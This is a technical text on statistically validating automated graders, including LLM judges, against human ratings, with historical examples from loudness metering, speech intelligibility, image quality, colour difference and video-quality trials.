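When two graders mark the same items, only the items on which exactly one of them matches the human label help show which grader is better. In the earlier chatbot example, the brief prompt wrongly passed three bad answers that the strict prompt caught, and the strict prompt wrongly failed four good answers that the brief prompt passed. The brief prompt was therefore right on four of these seven answers and the strict prompt on three, which is the most even split possible. *McNemar's test* calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the one observed would be if a fair coin decided which grader was right on each of these items.

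The same reasoning gives the number of items needed. If q is the share of items on which exactly one grader matches the human label and Δ is the true difference in agreement, the measured difference has variance (q − Δ²)/n. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

n = 7.85 × (q − Δ²) / Δ²

| Items on which exactly one grader matches | Items needed for a 2-point gap | Items needed for a 5-point gap |
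|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,950 | 310 |
| 20% | 3,900 | 620 |
| 30% | 5,900 | 930 |

Distinguishing two graders that are two points apart therefore takes roughly 2,000 to 4,000 rated items in ordinary cases. Testing each grader on a separate sample would take about 6,000 items per grader if both agree with people about 80% of the time. Random errors in the labels also raise the number of items needed. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the 1,950 items in the first row become about 5,400.

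For graders that give scores, the comparison is between two correlations. Sample correlations have a skewed distribution, especially near 1, so statisticians first apply *Fisher's transformation*:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The transformed value, z, is roughly normal with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). For a correlation of 0.70 on 200 items, z is 0.867 and its standard error is 0.071. Converting the ends of the 95% interval back to correlations gives 0.62 to 0.76.

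It would be a mistake to compare two graders by checking whether their intervals overlap, because the two correlations share the same items and the same human ratings, so they tend to rise and fall together. A test for *dependent correlations* takes this into account. The version that Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin published in 1992 uses the correlation r₁₂ between the two graders' own scores:

Z = (z₁ − z₂) × √{(n − 3) / [2(1 − r₁₂)h]}

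h = (1 − fm) / (1 − m)

where m is the mean of the two squared correlations and f is (1 − r₁₂)/[2(1 − m)], or 1 if that is smaller. A Z beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose that two graders correlate with people at 0.72 and 0.70, and with each other at 0.90. On 200 items Z is only 0.9. An 80% chance of detecting this difference takes about 1,850 items, or about 3,500 if the graders correlate with each other at 0.80.

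The *paired bootstrap* works for any measure of agreement, including kappa and Spearman correlation. The analyst draws n items at random from the n rated items, allowing repeats, and keeps each item's human label and both graders' outputs together. The analyst then recalculates the difference between the two graders' agreement with the human labels, repeats both steps a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the 95% confidence interval. If the items come in groups, such as several answers to one question, the analyst should draw whole groups, because answers to the same question are not independent.

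None of these tests is valid if one of the two graders was chosen by searching over the same items. Hu and Tang note that the error rate of McNemar's test holds for a single candidate fixed in advance and tested on new items. The final comparison should therefore use the held-out set, which is usually smaller. Searches that discard weak configurations early, such as successive halving, reduce the number of grader runs but don't enlarge the rated sample.

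A difference too small to establish can still be a reasonable basis for a choice. If two new prompts cost the same and nothing else separates them, the one with the higher score is more likely to be better. Replacing a prompt that already works is riskier, because most changes to a good prompt make it worse. In Hu and Tang's study, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first were improvements. In theory, the user should then require a minimum gain, which grows with the noise and with the average harm that changes do. But when Hu and Tang tried such a rule over whole runs, it did no better than accepting every apparent improvement, and neither did choosing on half the items and confirming on the other half.

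### A threshold with a guarantee

A judge that agrees with people on 78% of items may agree with them on 90% of those where it is confident. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use this to turn the choice of a confidence threshold into a statistical guarantee. Their judge picks the better of two answers and has a confidence score c for each pair. If c is at least λ, the verdict stands. Otherwise the pair goes to a stronger judge, or nobody gives a verdict. The user sets a tolerated rate of disagreement α and a tolerated chance of failure δ, and the method finds a λ such that

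P(judge agrees with human | c ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the human-labelled calibration set.

The search starts at a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, the method counts the calibration items the judge would decide and the disagreements among them, then uses the binomial distribution to calculate an upper confidence limit for the true disagreement rate. It stops when this limit exceeds α and keeps the last threshold that passed. If α and δ are both 10% and the judge decides 100 calibration items at some threshold, that threshold passes with five disagreements but fails with six. Requiring only an observed rate of at most 10% would allow ten disagreements, and the true rate would then exceed 10% about half the time.

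Jung and colleagues tested the method on pairs of summaries with 500 calibration labels, a target of 90% agreement and δ at 10%. They chained three judges from cheap to expensive and divided δ among them. Over 1,000 random splits, the system met the target in 90.8% of cases and gave verdicts on 55.7% of pairs. When they set the threshold from the observed rate alone, single judges met the target in 47.5% to 79% of cases. Dividing δ is also the safe course when calibrating several prompts on the same labels and keeping the one that decides the most items. With ten prompts, each would need a δ of 1% to keep the overall risk at 10%.

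The guarantee assumes that calibration items and future items are drawn independently from the same source. In one test of this assumption, the calibration set and the test set contained answers from different chatbots, and the method still met its targets in more than 90% of splits. This result is encouraging for new chatbots of a similar kind, but it is weaker evidence for new subjects or users. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026), which presents a related method, recommends monitoring for shifts in the data and recalibrating when they grow too large.

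Jung and colleagues also assume that disagreement becomes rarer as confidence rises. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that this isn't always true of GPT-4's confidence, and trained a separate estimator to rank judgements by confidence more reliably. The problem grows when the judge must choose among many answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, compared agreement at pairs of confidence thresholds. For one judge of summaries, the stricter threshold had lower agreement in 14% of pairs with five candidate answers and 34% with twenty. They propose calibrating a shortlist first and then a choice from it. If the shortlist contains the human favourite 95% of the time and the choice from it is right 95% of the time, the combined guarantee is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. This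 guarantee also assumes that the shortlist misses the favourite less often when the judge is more confident.

The guarantee covers the average over the items the judge decides. These tend to be easier. In a sample of chatbot comparisons, an average of 90% of annotators sided with the majority on items the judge decided, compared with 82% on those it declined. A leaderboard built only from decided items could therefore favour systems whose failures are hard to judge.

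### Correcting the grader instead of trusting it

Someone who needs only a system's average score can let the grader mark everything, estimate its average error from a few human labels, and remove that error. This is *prediction-powered inference*. If g is the grader's score and h the human label, with N items that only the grader marks and n others that both mark, then

estimate = (mean of g on the N items) + (mean of h − g on the n items)

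The first term may be badly biased, but the second cancels the bias on average, whatever its cause, provided that both sets are random samples from the same source. The variance is

Var(g)/N + Var(h − g)/n

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 chatbot answers, and people and the judge both mark another 200. Of those 200, the judge passes 20 that people fail and fails 4 that people pass. The mean of h − g, the human mark minus the judge's, is (4 − 20)/200 = −0.08, so the corrected pass rate is 72%. The variance of h − g is 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136, so the standard error of the corrected estimate is √(0.16/10,000 + 0.1136/200) = 0.024, or 2.4 points. The 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of 3.2 points. People would have to label about 345 answers to match the corrected estimate's precision without a judge.

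With a poor judge, h − g can vary more than h does, and the corrected estimate is then worse than the plain human mean. A weighted average of the two avoids this. With the best weights, the 200 labels in the example give an estimate about as precise as 375 human labels would alone.

Marking more answers with the judge would help very little from here, because nearly all the remaining variance comes from the 200 human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this is a general limit. For PASS/FAIL verdicts and random sampling, no unbiased method can make human labels worth more than

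1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the example the limit is 1.9. For a judge that correlates with people at only 0.3, it is 1.1.

They also prove that if the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated system's own score, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of two. Suppose a system gives 90 good answers out of 100 and the judge agrees with people on 90. If the judge fails all 10 bad answers and 10 good ones, it reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor of 1.8. A judge that passes every answer has the same agreement rate but does not reduce the number of labels needed.

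In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the possible saving from using a judge's verdicts stayed below a factor of two, except when strong models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped a little. The limit is looser when judging is easier than answering, for example when the judge can compare an answer with a worked solution. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system it evaluates could save up to a factor of four.

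The same paper shows why a judge's scores need correction even when its agreement rate is high. A judge that agrees with people on a share r of items can still make a system's average score too high or too low by as much as 1 − r. In the worst case it overrates one system and underrates the other, so the ranking is guaranteed to be correct only when the gap between them is larger than 2(1 − r). For two systems that are two percentage points apart, that guarantee requires more than 99% agreement on each system's items.

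Prediction-powered inference can fail when the labelled answers come from a different mix than the rest. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, therefore recommend an older correction from medical screening, which uses the judge's error rates on good and bad answers separately:

estimate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of answers the judge passes, q₁ the share of good answers it passes and q₀ the share of bad answers it fails. In the example, q₁ is 140/144 and q₀ is 36/56, and the formula again gives 72%. Suppose an improved chatbot gives 90% good answers and the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge then passes 91% of the new chatbot's answers. Subtracting the old average error of 8 points gives 83%, while the formula gives the correct 90%. But the formula also fails if the judge's error rates are different for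 the new chatbot, for instance because the judge favours its style. The safest course is to label some of the new chatbot's answers.

Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In one case, with a judge that passes 90% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones, they needed about 200 human labels to get an interval narrower than 10 points. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for this method to beat using the same number of human labels to evaluate the systems directly. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

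Other recent work relaxes some of the requirements. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) replaces the trusted labels with several imperfect measurements of each item. The errors in these measurements must be independent after accounting for known features of the items, an assumption that language models with similar training could easily break. *Who Drifted* (2026) deals with judges whose behaviour changes over time, which makes an old correction wrong even if the evaluated system hasn't changed.

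Any bias in human labels carries over into corrections based on them. If the people in the example had wrongly passed 12 of the 200 answers and made no other mistakes, the true pass rate would be about 66%, but the corrected estimate would still be 72%. Lee and colleagues treat human judgement as the truth by definition, while Dorner and colleagues point out that crowdworkers can be biased too. A small set of expert labels can correct crowdworkers' ratings just as human labels correct a judge, with the same limit on savings.

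## Laboratory calibration: loudness, speech and colour

Scientists who study hearing and vision have set instruments by people's judgements for about a century. In 1933 Harvey Fletcher and Wilden Munson of Bell Laboratories had listeners compare tones of different pitch with a reference tone of 1,000 Hz. The results gave *equal-loudness curves*, which show how much energy a tone of each pitch must have to sound as loud as the reference. Low tones must have much more than tones in the middle of the range. Makers of sound-level meters built approximations of these curves into their instruments as *frequency weightings*, filters that make a meter less sensitive to the pitches people hear less well.

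Work on speech began even earlier, at Bell Laboratories around 1920, according to *An Algorithm for Intelligibility Prediction of Time–Frequency Weighted Noisy Speech* (Taal, Hendriks and colleagues, 2011). The resulting *articulation index* predicts how well listeners will understand speech in noise. It takes the ratio of speech to noise in several frequency bands, limits each ratio to a fixed range, and averages them, giving more weight to the bands that matter more for understanding.

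Results from simple sounds are not enough to predict how loud a real programme will seem. Skovenborg and Nielsen (2004) point out in *Evaluation of Different Loudness Models* that classical loudness research used steady or artificial sounds, and that nobody had yet established an accurate model for the music, speech and commercials on radio and television.

### Ten loudness meters and a baseline

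In the early 2000s, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) looked for a meter that would help broadcasters make programmes sound equally loud. Seven companies and research organisations submitted ten meters. *Evaluation of Objective Loudness Meters* (Soulodre, 2004) compared the meters' readings with the results of listening tests at five sites around the world.

The ITU's *Algorithms to measure audio programme loudness and true-peak audio level* (2007) describes how the 97 listeners rated 96 clips from real broadcasts. They turned each clip up or down until it sounded as loud as a recording of a woman speaking English, and the change in volume, in decibels, was the rating. Matching avoids a weakness of the mean opinion score, which is that listeners can spread their ratings out to fill the scale.

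Soulodre added two very simple meters as a baseline. Both measure the average energy of the sound:

Leq = 10 log₁₀[(1/T) ∫ (x/x_ref)² dt]

Here x is the signal after any filtering, x_ref is a fixed reference level and T is the length of the clip. One baseline had no filter, and the other, Leq(RLB), had one that reduces very low frequencies. Leq(RLB) did best, with a correlation of 0.982 with the listeners' ratings, although some of the submitted meters, which used detailed models of hearing, were as good within statistical error. The unfiltered baseline was almost as good as Leq(RLB).

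Some of the losing entrants suggested that the simple meter had won because the clips were not varied enough. The ITU invited them to submit clips they expected to be harder for the meter, and two did. Twenty listeners then rated 96 new clips. The ITU's eventual standard, BS.1770, extends Leq(RLB) by adding a filter for the acoustic effect of the head and summing the channels of stereo and surround sound. Its readings correlated at 0.985 with the new ratings. This is a tougher check than an ordinary held-out set, because people who stood to gain if the meter failed chose some of the clips.

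A third test, with 144 mono, stereo and surround clips, gave a correlation of 0.980. Even a correlation this high can be little help in choosing an individual setting. The original design boosted the surround channels by 4 dB and the final standard by 1.5 dB, but the change had no significant effect on the results.

### Rise and fall times

Producers also need a meter that follows the sound as they mix. The meter's *rise time* sets how fast the reading climbs when the sound gets louder, and its *fall time* sets how fast the reading drops afterwards. The ITU's *Short-term loudness metering* (Report BS.2103-1, 2008) describes a search over both settings by the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC).

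The ABC used 49 clips from the earlier study and the ratings of 41 Australian listeners. For each pair of times, the researchers took the meter's average reading over each clip and correlated it with how loud people had judged the whole clip. These are some of the correlations with the BS.1770 frequency weighting:

| Rise time | Fall 0.1 s | Fall 0.2 s | Fall 0.5 s | Fall 1.0 s | Fall 2.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
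| 0.1 s | 0.9677 | 0.9721 | 0.9735 | 0.9717 | 0.9671 |
| 0.2 s | – | 0.9677 | 0.9733 | 0.9729 | 0.9702 |
| 0.5 s | – | – | 0.9677 | 0.9730 | 0.9731 |

The best pair, at 0.9735, combines a 0.1 s rise with a 0.5 s fall. Every pair with equal times gives 0.9677.

The 49 clips are probably too few to separate these two figures. By Fisher's transformation, the 95% interval around 0.9735 runs from 0.953 to 0.985. The test for dependent correlations also needs the correlation between the two meters' readings, which the ITU does not give. If it is 0.99, Z is 1.2, well short of significance. The difference is significant only if that correlation is above about 0.996, which is possible for two meters that differ only in timing. Searching many pairs would normally call for a stricter standard, but this pair was a natural candidate before the search because researchers at CBS Laboratories had recommended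 0.1 and 0.5 s in 1967.

Even if the gain is real, it is small. The scatter around the line of best fit shrinks by about 9%, or roughly 0.1 dB, which is less than the 0.25 dB steps in which listeners set the volume. The optimum is also not sharp. Rise and fall times of 0.5 and 2.0 s give 0.9731, which is too close to the best result to tell apart with 49 clips.

The ITU recommended equal rise and fall times, despite a correlation 0.006 lower, because they make the moving meter consistent with the long-term BS.1770 measurement. A meter that rises quickly and falls slowly stays high after loud moments, so its average reading is too high. With the pair that had the highest correlation, the average was 2.2 dB higher than with equal times, and users would have needed a correction factor to compare it with the long-term measurement.

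The listening test could not show how long the equal times should be, because smoothing with equal times leaves a clip's average reading unchanged. Times of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 s therefore all produce the same correlation. The ITU left the choice to manufacturers and users, but set a minimum of 0.1 s because a faster meter would exaggerate swings in loudness and tire the eyes. Operators in Japanese trials preferred a meter slower than this minimum.

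Frequency weighting mattered more than timing. The ABC and the University of Sydney had derived an alternative weighting from a listening test with bands of noise. Without adjustment of rise and fall times, its correlation with the ratings was 0.935, compared with 0.968 for the BS.1770 weighting and 0.961 for no weighting. Yet the alternative weighting seemed to follow momentary loudness better when the researchers watched the moving bar.

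These results are compatible because the listeners had judged the overall loudness of whole clips. The ITU chose this reference because a producer's meter should show how much each moment is likely to add to the programme's loudness. Someone who wanted to display momentary loudness would need ratings of moments, and might then choose the weighting that came last here, although the evidence for it is only an informal impression. Lavoie and Soulodre devised new listening tests when they began work on a real-time meter, because their existing algorithm gave a single reading for a whole clip.

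How people read a meter is a setting too. The ABC also tested the peak programme meter, an older instrument for watching signal peaks. Readings taken at the midpoint of its swings correlated at 0.967 with perceived loudness, almost exactly as well as BS.1770. The correlation fell to 0.943 for readings taken near the top.

All these correlations are high partly because the clips differed greatly in loudness. The BS.1770 meter's typical error of 1.1 dB and correlation of 0.968 together imply that the clips' loudness had a standard deviation of about 4.4 dB. If that standard deviation had been 2 dB, the same error would have given a correlation of about 0.84.

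### Speech intelligibility

Noise-reduction software changes speech in ways that the articulation index and its successors handle poorly. Several of the older measures predict that such software makes noisy speech easier to understand, although listening tests generally find no improvement. Taal and colleagues designed *short-time objective intelligibility* (STOI) for this kind of speech. It compares a processed recording with a clean one:

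1. Remove the silent stretches and split both recordings into 15 frequency bands.
2. In each band, trace how the sound level rises and falls, and cut the trace into overlapping segments of 384 milliseconds, with 30 values in each.
3. Scale each processed segment to the same energy as the clean one, then cap any value that is too far above the matching clean value.
4. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the 30 clean values and the 30 processed values.
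5. Average the correlations over all bands and segments.

Once a moment of speech is unintelligible, the cap prevents further damage to it from lowering the score. STOI's only two free settings are the segment length and the level of the cap.

Taal and colleagues chose both settings using one listening test. Fifteen Danish listeners had heard sentences in 168 combinations of noise and processing, and an operator had counted the words they repeated correctly. The researchers tried several segment lengths and caps and kept the pair that gave the highest correlation with these word counts. Segment length made more difference than the cap.

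They then left the settings unchanged for two other tests. In one, 15 Danish listeners heard noisy speech before and after treatment by two noise-reduction programs. In the other, seven American listeners heard English sentences that researchers had cleaned up imperfectly on purpose. STOI's predictions had a correlation above 0.9 with the listeners' scores in all three tests, and the typical error was below 9 percentage points. STOI also correctly predicted that the noise-reduction programs would make no significant difference to intelligibility. An engineer relying on one of the older measures could have wrongly concluded that such a program made speech easier to understand.

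The check depended partly on the new data. Before calculating each correlation, Taal and colleagues converted STOI scores into predicted percentages using an S-shaped curve with two adjustable parameters. They reused the Danish curve for the second Danish test but fitted a new one to the American results, because the English sentences were harder to guess. The curve never changes the order of the scores, so it can improve the correlation only by straightening the relationship. STOI also had the best average rank correlation of the six measures tested, although one rival did slightly better on the American test.

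The winning segment length, 384 milliseconds, was also plausible before the search. Earlier experiments had shown that people still understand speech without its fluctuations in level slower than two or three per second. This suggests segments of roughly 333 to 500 milliseconds, and a 384-millisecond segment captures fluctuations down to 2.6 per second. A result of 20 milliseconds or 20 seconds would have given more reason to suspect chance.

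### Fine and coarse detail in pictures

*Structural similarity* (SSIM) measures how closely a compressed or damaged picture resembles the original. For two matching patches x and y, it multiplies three comparisons:

brightness: l = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)

contrast: c = (2σₓσᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)

structure: s = (σₓᵧ + C₃) / (σₓσᵧ + C₃)

Here μ is the mean pixel value, σ the standard deviation and σₓᵧ the covariance. The small constants C₁ to C₃ prevent division by numbers near zero. Apart from its constant, s is the Pearson correlation between the pixels of the two patches.

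How visible a detail is depends on the screen and the viewing distance, so a comparison at one resolution suits only some conditions. In 2003 Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik, in *Multi-scale Structural Similarity for Image Quality Assessment*, proposed repeating the comparison at five scales, halving the resolution each time, and combining the results:

MS-SSIM = l₅^w₅ × (c₁s₁)^w₁ × (c₂s₂)^w₂ × … × (c₅s₅)^w₅

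The weights w₁ to w₅ set how much each scale counts. Measurements of the eye's sensitivity to fine and coarse patterns offered a guide, but they used simple patterns that were barely visible, whereas the damage in a compressed photograph is often obvious.

Wang and colleagues therefore set the weights with a matching experiment. For each of ten small pictures, they made 60 distorted versions, with 12 amounts of pixel error at each of the five scales. Eight observers, one of them an author, picked one version from each scale so that the five looked equally good. If people accept a large distortion at one scale as no worse than a small distortion at another, the first scale deserves less weight. The average choices gave weights of 0.045, 0.286, 0.300, 0.236 and 0.133, from finest to coarsest. Each observer's choices varied more across pictures than different observers' choices varied for the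 same picture, so adding pictures would probably have improved the weights more than adding observers.

The final test used different pictures and a different task. On 344 compressed images, the multi-scale measure correlated with mean opinion scores at 0.969 and the best single scale at 0.963. If the two measures correlate with each other above about 0.97, as seems likely, 344 independent images are enough to distinguish their performance. The single scale also had a slight advantage because it was chosen as the best of five on these same images. Even so, Wang and colleagues called their calibration method "still rather crude".

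Charrier, Knoblauch and colleagues (2012), in *Optimizing Multiscale SSIM for Compression via MLDS*, later obtained very different weights. Thirty observers looked at compressed versions of 15 pictures and judged which of two pairs differed more in quality. The researchers then fitted 15 weights to these judgements, one each for brightness, contrast and structure at every scale. The finest scale received 96% of the weight for contrast, compared with 4% in the original.

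On one public collection of rated images, the new weights raised the overall Spearman correlation from 0.946 to 0.976 but lowered the correlation for blurred images from 0.973 to 0.963. On another, the overall correlation rose only from 0.854 to 0.860, and the correlation for images with altered contrast fell from 0.635 to 0.543. Tuning the weights to compression improved the measure for compressed images but often made it worse for other kinds of distortion. Weights this different can agree with people about equally well, so high agreement is weak evidence that any particular weight is right.

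### Colour differences

Makers of paint and textiles use formulas to decide whether a batch matches its standard colour. The older CIELAB formula, from the International Commission on Illumination (CIE), describes a colour by its lightness L\*, its position from green to red a\* and its position from blue to yellow b\*. The difference between two colours is the distance between them:

ΔE = √[(ΔL\*)² + (Δa\*)² + (Δb\*)²]

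Equal distances do not always look equal, however. The CIE's later formula, CIEDE2000, corrects for this:

ΔE₀₀ = √[(ΔL′/k_L S_L)² + (ΔC′/k_C S_C)² + (ΔH′/k_H S_H)² + R_T(ΔC′/k_C S_C)(ΔH′/k_H S_H)]

ΔL′, ΔC′ and ΔH′ are differences in lightness, vividness and hue. The S terms adjust the scale for different parts of the colour range, and R_T corrects for blues. Users can adjust the k terms for viewing conditions, and the textile industry commonly sets k_L to 2.

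Luo, Cui and Rigg (2001), in *The development of the CIE 2000 colour-difference formula*, built the formula on four sets of visual judgements. *Development of colour-difference formulae* (Luo, 2002) explains that observers in experiments of this kind compare the difference between two coloured samples with the difference between two reference samples, often greys. Averaging over observers gives a visual difference ΔV for each pair. The CIE chose this kind of data because the formula was supposed to measure visual difference. It did not use judgements of whether a customer would accept a batch, which interest industry more, because production costs and customers' opinions affect them.

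Luo also found that different statistics could favour different formulas. Colour scientists at first combined several measures into one index, then replaced it with the *standardised residual sum of squares* (STRESS):

STRESS = 100 × √[Σ(ΔEᵢ − FΔVᵢ)² / Σ(FΔVᵢ)²], where F = ΣΔEᵢ² / ΣΔEᵢΔVᵢ

STRESS is 0 when the formula's values are exactly proportional to the visual differences, and a higher STRESS means worse agreement. If observers judge three differences as 1, 2 and 3 and a formula gives 1, 2 and 4, STRESS is 13. Doubling all the formula's values doesn't change STRESS, but adding a constant to them changes STRESS without changing the Pearson correlation.

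*CIE/ISO new standard* (Melgosa, 2013) reports a STRESS of 43.9 for CIELAB, 32.1 for the intermediate formula CIE94 and 27.5 for CIEDE2000 in the pooled data, weighted so that each laboratory counts about equally. The correction for vividness matters most, since removing it from CIEDE2000 raises STRESS by 17.7 points, while removing the correction for greys raises it by only 1.2.

Results for the separate laboratories are less tidy. TU Berlin's *Performance (STRESS values) for small colour difference data (SCD)* also includes CMC, a formula that industry was already using:

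| Data set | Colour pairs | CIELAB | CMC | CIE94 | CIEDE2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFD | 2,776 | 42.4 | 30.8 | 33.7 | 29.5 |
| Witt | 418 | 51.7 | 35.2 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| RIT-DuPont | 312 | 33.4 | 27.2 | 20.3 | 19.5 |
| Leeds | 307 | 40.0 | 24.6 | 30.4 | 19.2 |

CMC beats CIE94 on the BFD and Leeds data but does worse on the other two datasets. All four differences are significant by the usual test for STRESS, which compares the ratio of the two squared values with the F distribution. Someone with data from a single laboratory could therefore have chosen either formula with apparent confidence, and would have needed the other laboratories' data to discover the problem.

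CIEDE2000 performs best on all four sets, but it was developed using them. On a fifth set of 446 pairs, its STRESS is 29.3, compared with 28.7 for CIE94 and 42.1 for CIELAB. Its advantage over CIELAB clearly holds on new data, and its small difference from CIE94 is well within sampling error.

*Notes on the application of the standardized residual sum of squares index* (Melgosa, Garcia and colleagues, 2011) describes how STRESS can also measure how far one observer departs from the panel's average. Formulas and observers can then be compared on the same scale, but a formula that beats the typical observer may still have room to improve. For example, if single observers have a STRESS of 35 against the true average judgement, the mean of 20 independent observers would have a STRESS of about 8. A formula with a STRESS of 27.5 would beat the typical observer but still be well above the limit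 set by the panel's random error.

The visual data also contain mistakes. Morillas, Gómez-Robledo and colleagues report in *Method to determine the degrees of consistency in experimental datasets* (2016) that, after CIEDE2000 was developed, researchers discovered that one of the four sets had been used wrongly and corrected the pool. Morillas and colleagues also found two pairs of greens with nearly identical measurements but visual differences of 2.26 and 0.36, so at least one of these judgements must be badly wrong. Huertas (2024) has since removed inconsistent pairs from several collections. However, Morillas and colleagues use CIEDE2000 itself to help decide which pairs are inconsistent, and removing pairs that fit the formula unusually badly could make it look better than it is.

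### Strengths and limits of laboratory tests

Random rater error was a minor problem in the loudness tests. Twenty listeners matched sounds under controlled conditions, and their mean rating had a correlation of 0.985 with the meter. Unless the meter's errors were correlated with the listeners', this implies that the mean rating had a reliability of at least 0.97.

Physical theory also kept the searches small. The ABC did not try every possible way of smoothing a meter reading, because measurements of how loud short tones sound had already pointed to a filter that rises and decays exponentially. With a time constant of 0.1 s, this filter matched the measured growth of loudness to within 0.1 dB, while a plain moving average was off by up to 2 dB. Searching fewer candidates reduces the chance of picking one that agrees with human judgements only by luck, and a winner that also fits independent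 measurements is more credible.

Experimenters can also design stimuli to separate one cause from another. Wang and colleagues kept the total pixel error constant while moving it between scales, which ordinary photographs would not allow. But the resulting settings may fail on stimuli outside the tested range. The ITU warns that BS.1770 is generally unsuitable for pure tones, and Pestana reports in *Analyzing the ITU Loudness Measurement Towards Better Evaluation of Narrow-band Material* that it often underestimates the loudness of hi-hats, shakers and tambourines. CIEDE2000 assumes large, untextured samples that touch each other on a grey background under specified light. Like the other formulas that Melgosa compared, it performs much worse on differences below one CIELAB unit.

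Loudness and colour difference are perceptions, so a bias that all the raters share is not an error in these tests, though it would be in judgements of fact. Intelligibility can be checked against the words the speaker said, which the experimenters knew.

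## Blind trials on new ratings: video, speech and translation

The ITU's loudness trial tested rival organisations' meters against the same listening test. In a *blind trial*, developers must also hand in a finished grader before they see the test items or any ratings of them. The organisers then choose the items, collect the ratings and score all the graders together. Like a held-out set, this stops developers from tuning a grader to the test. It also means that the organisers make choices a developer working alone would make, such as which items to include, whom to ask for ratings and which measure of agreement to report.

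### The first video trial

Engineers from broadcasters, telephone companies and research institutes founded the Video Quality Experts Group (VQEG) in 1997 to help the ITU find a measure of picture quality worth standardising. The *Final Report from the Video Quality Experts Group* (2000) describes the first trial. Ten organisations, including NASA and the Japanese broadcaster NHK, each submitted one grader. Most graders compared a processed video with the original, and many used a model of human vision.

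The group's members voted on 16 kinds of processing, from studio tape copied many times to heavily compressed video. Independent laboratories chose the 20 source clips and the exact compression settings, and revealed them only after the developers submitted their graders. Because the developers ran the graders themselves, the laboratories recalculated the scores for 32 clips and checked that they matched to within 0.1%.

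Eight laboratories showed the clips to 297 people. Because the rating of a clip depends on which other clips people see, VQEG ran separate tests for high and low quality, each in the 50-hertz and 60-hertz television formats. Each of the four tests applied nine kinds of processing to ten clips, making 90 items. Viewers watched the original and the processed version twice each, in random order, and marked both on a continuous scale from "bad" to "excellent". The organisers discarded ten viewers whose votes were incomplete, erratic or extreme, then averaged the difference between the two marks across the remaining viewers to get each item's label.

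The organisers used four statistics. The first was the Pearson correlation between the ratings and the grader's scores, after fitting an S-shaped curve to convert the scores to the rating scale. The second was a version of this correlation that accounted for how much viewers disagreed about each clip. The third was the Spearman correlation, and the fourth was the *outlier ratio*, the share of clips for which the prediction differed from the mean rating by more than two standard errors.

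One entry dropped out because its developers had run it only on the kinds of processing that suited it. Of the other nine, seven or eight were "statistically equivalent", depending on the statistic. They were also equivalent to *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), a simple formula that the group had added as a baseline only after the trial was under way:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Here MSE is the average squared difference between the pixels of the two videos. VQEG did not recommend any grader to the ITU and concluded that none could replace viewers.

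"Statistically equivalent" means only that the trial found no significant difference between the graders. Ten graders make 45 pairs, so the organisers widened their confidence intervals to avoid false positives. For a correlation of 0.80 on 90 items, the widened interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.89. The formal comparison used just four correlations per grader, one from each test, so it could easily have missed real differences.

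VQEG suggested three reasons why PSNR did so well. Earlier studies had used a narrower range of video, to which developers could tune their more complicated graders. Everyone in the trial watched from the same distance, so PSNR's inability to account for viewing distance mattered less. The organisers had also aligned each processed clip with its original before grading, and misalignment is known to make PSNR much less accurate. An engineer with unaligned video could therefore not assume that PSNR would do as well as the other graders.

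In their comments on the results, several developers pointed to a comparison that favoured their own entry. NASA noted that its grader was the best in the high-quality tests. The Brazilian laboratory CPqD listed groups of clips on which its grader had beaten PSNR. The Dutch and Swiss telephone companies KPN and Swisscom had trained their grader almost entirely on 50-hertz video, and reported that simple retraining fixed its poor results on 60-hertz video. These remarks may all be right, but the developers made them after seeing the ratings, and under the trial's rules the remarks could not change the conclusion.

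### Later video rounds

VQEG released the first trial's ratings, which gave developers far more data for tuning but made those ratings unusable for another blind test. Its *Full Reference Television Phase I* warns that researchers must not compare graders trained on these data with the original entries.

The second trial focused more narrowly on the distribution of compressed digital television, but each test covered a wide range of quality. VQEG's *Final Report from the Video Quality Experts Group* (2003) explains that graders now had to align the videos themselves because standards bodies preferred a complete system. Six organisations completed the trial. There were 64 items in each of two television formats, with 66 viewers for the 525-line format and 27 for the 625-line format.

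The graders' correlations with the ratings ranged from 0.681 to 0.94. By the first trial's method of comparing correlations, however, two graders would have had to differ by 0.35 in the 525-line test, or 0.55 in the 625-line test, to count as different. All six would have tied again. VQEG therefore also used individual ratings instead of averages:

F = (variance of ratings around the grader's predictions) / (variance of ratings around a perfect grader's predictions)

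A perfect grader predicts the mean rating of every clip exactly, so the only variance left is the viewers' disagreement with one another. No grader had an F below about 1.07, which would have made it indistinguishable from a perfect one. The F test did separate the graders from each other, with the entries from British Telecom and the US agency NTIA beating the rest in the 525-line test. In the 625-line test, NTIA's entry shared the lead with three others. The best graders also beat PSNR in both tests, and according to VQEG's *Full Reference Television Phase II*, the ITU judged four of the graders accurate enough to standardise.

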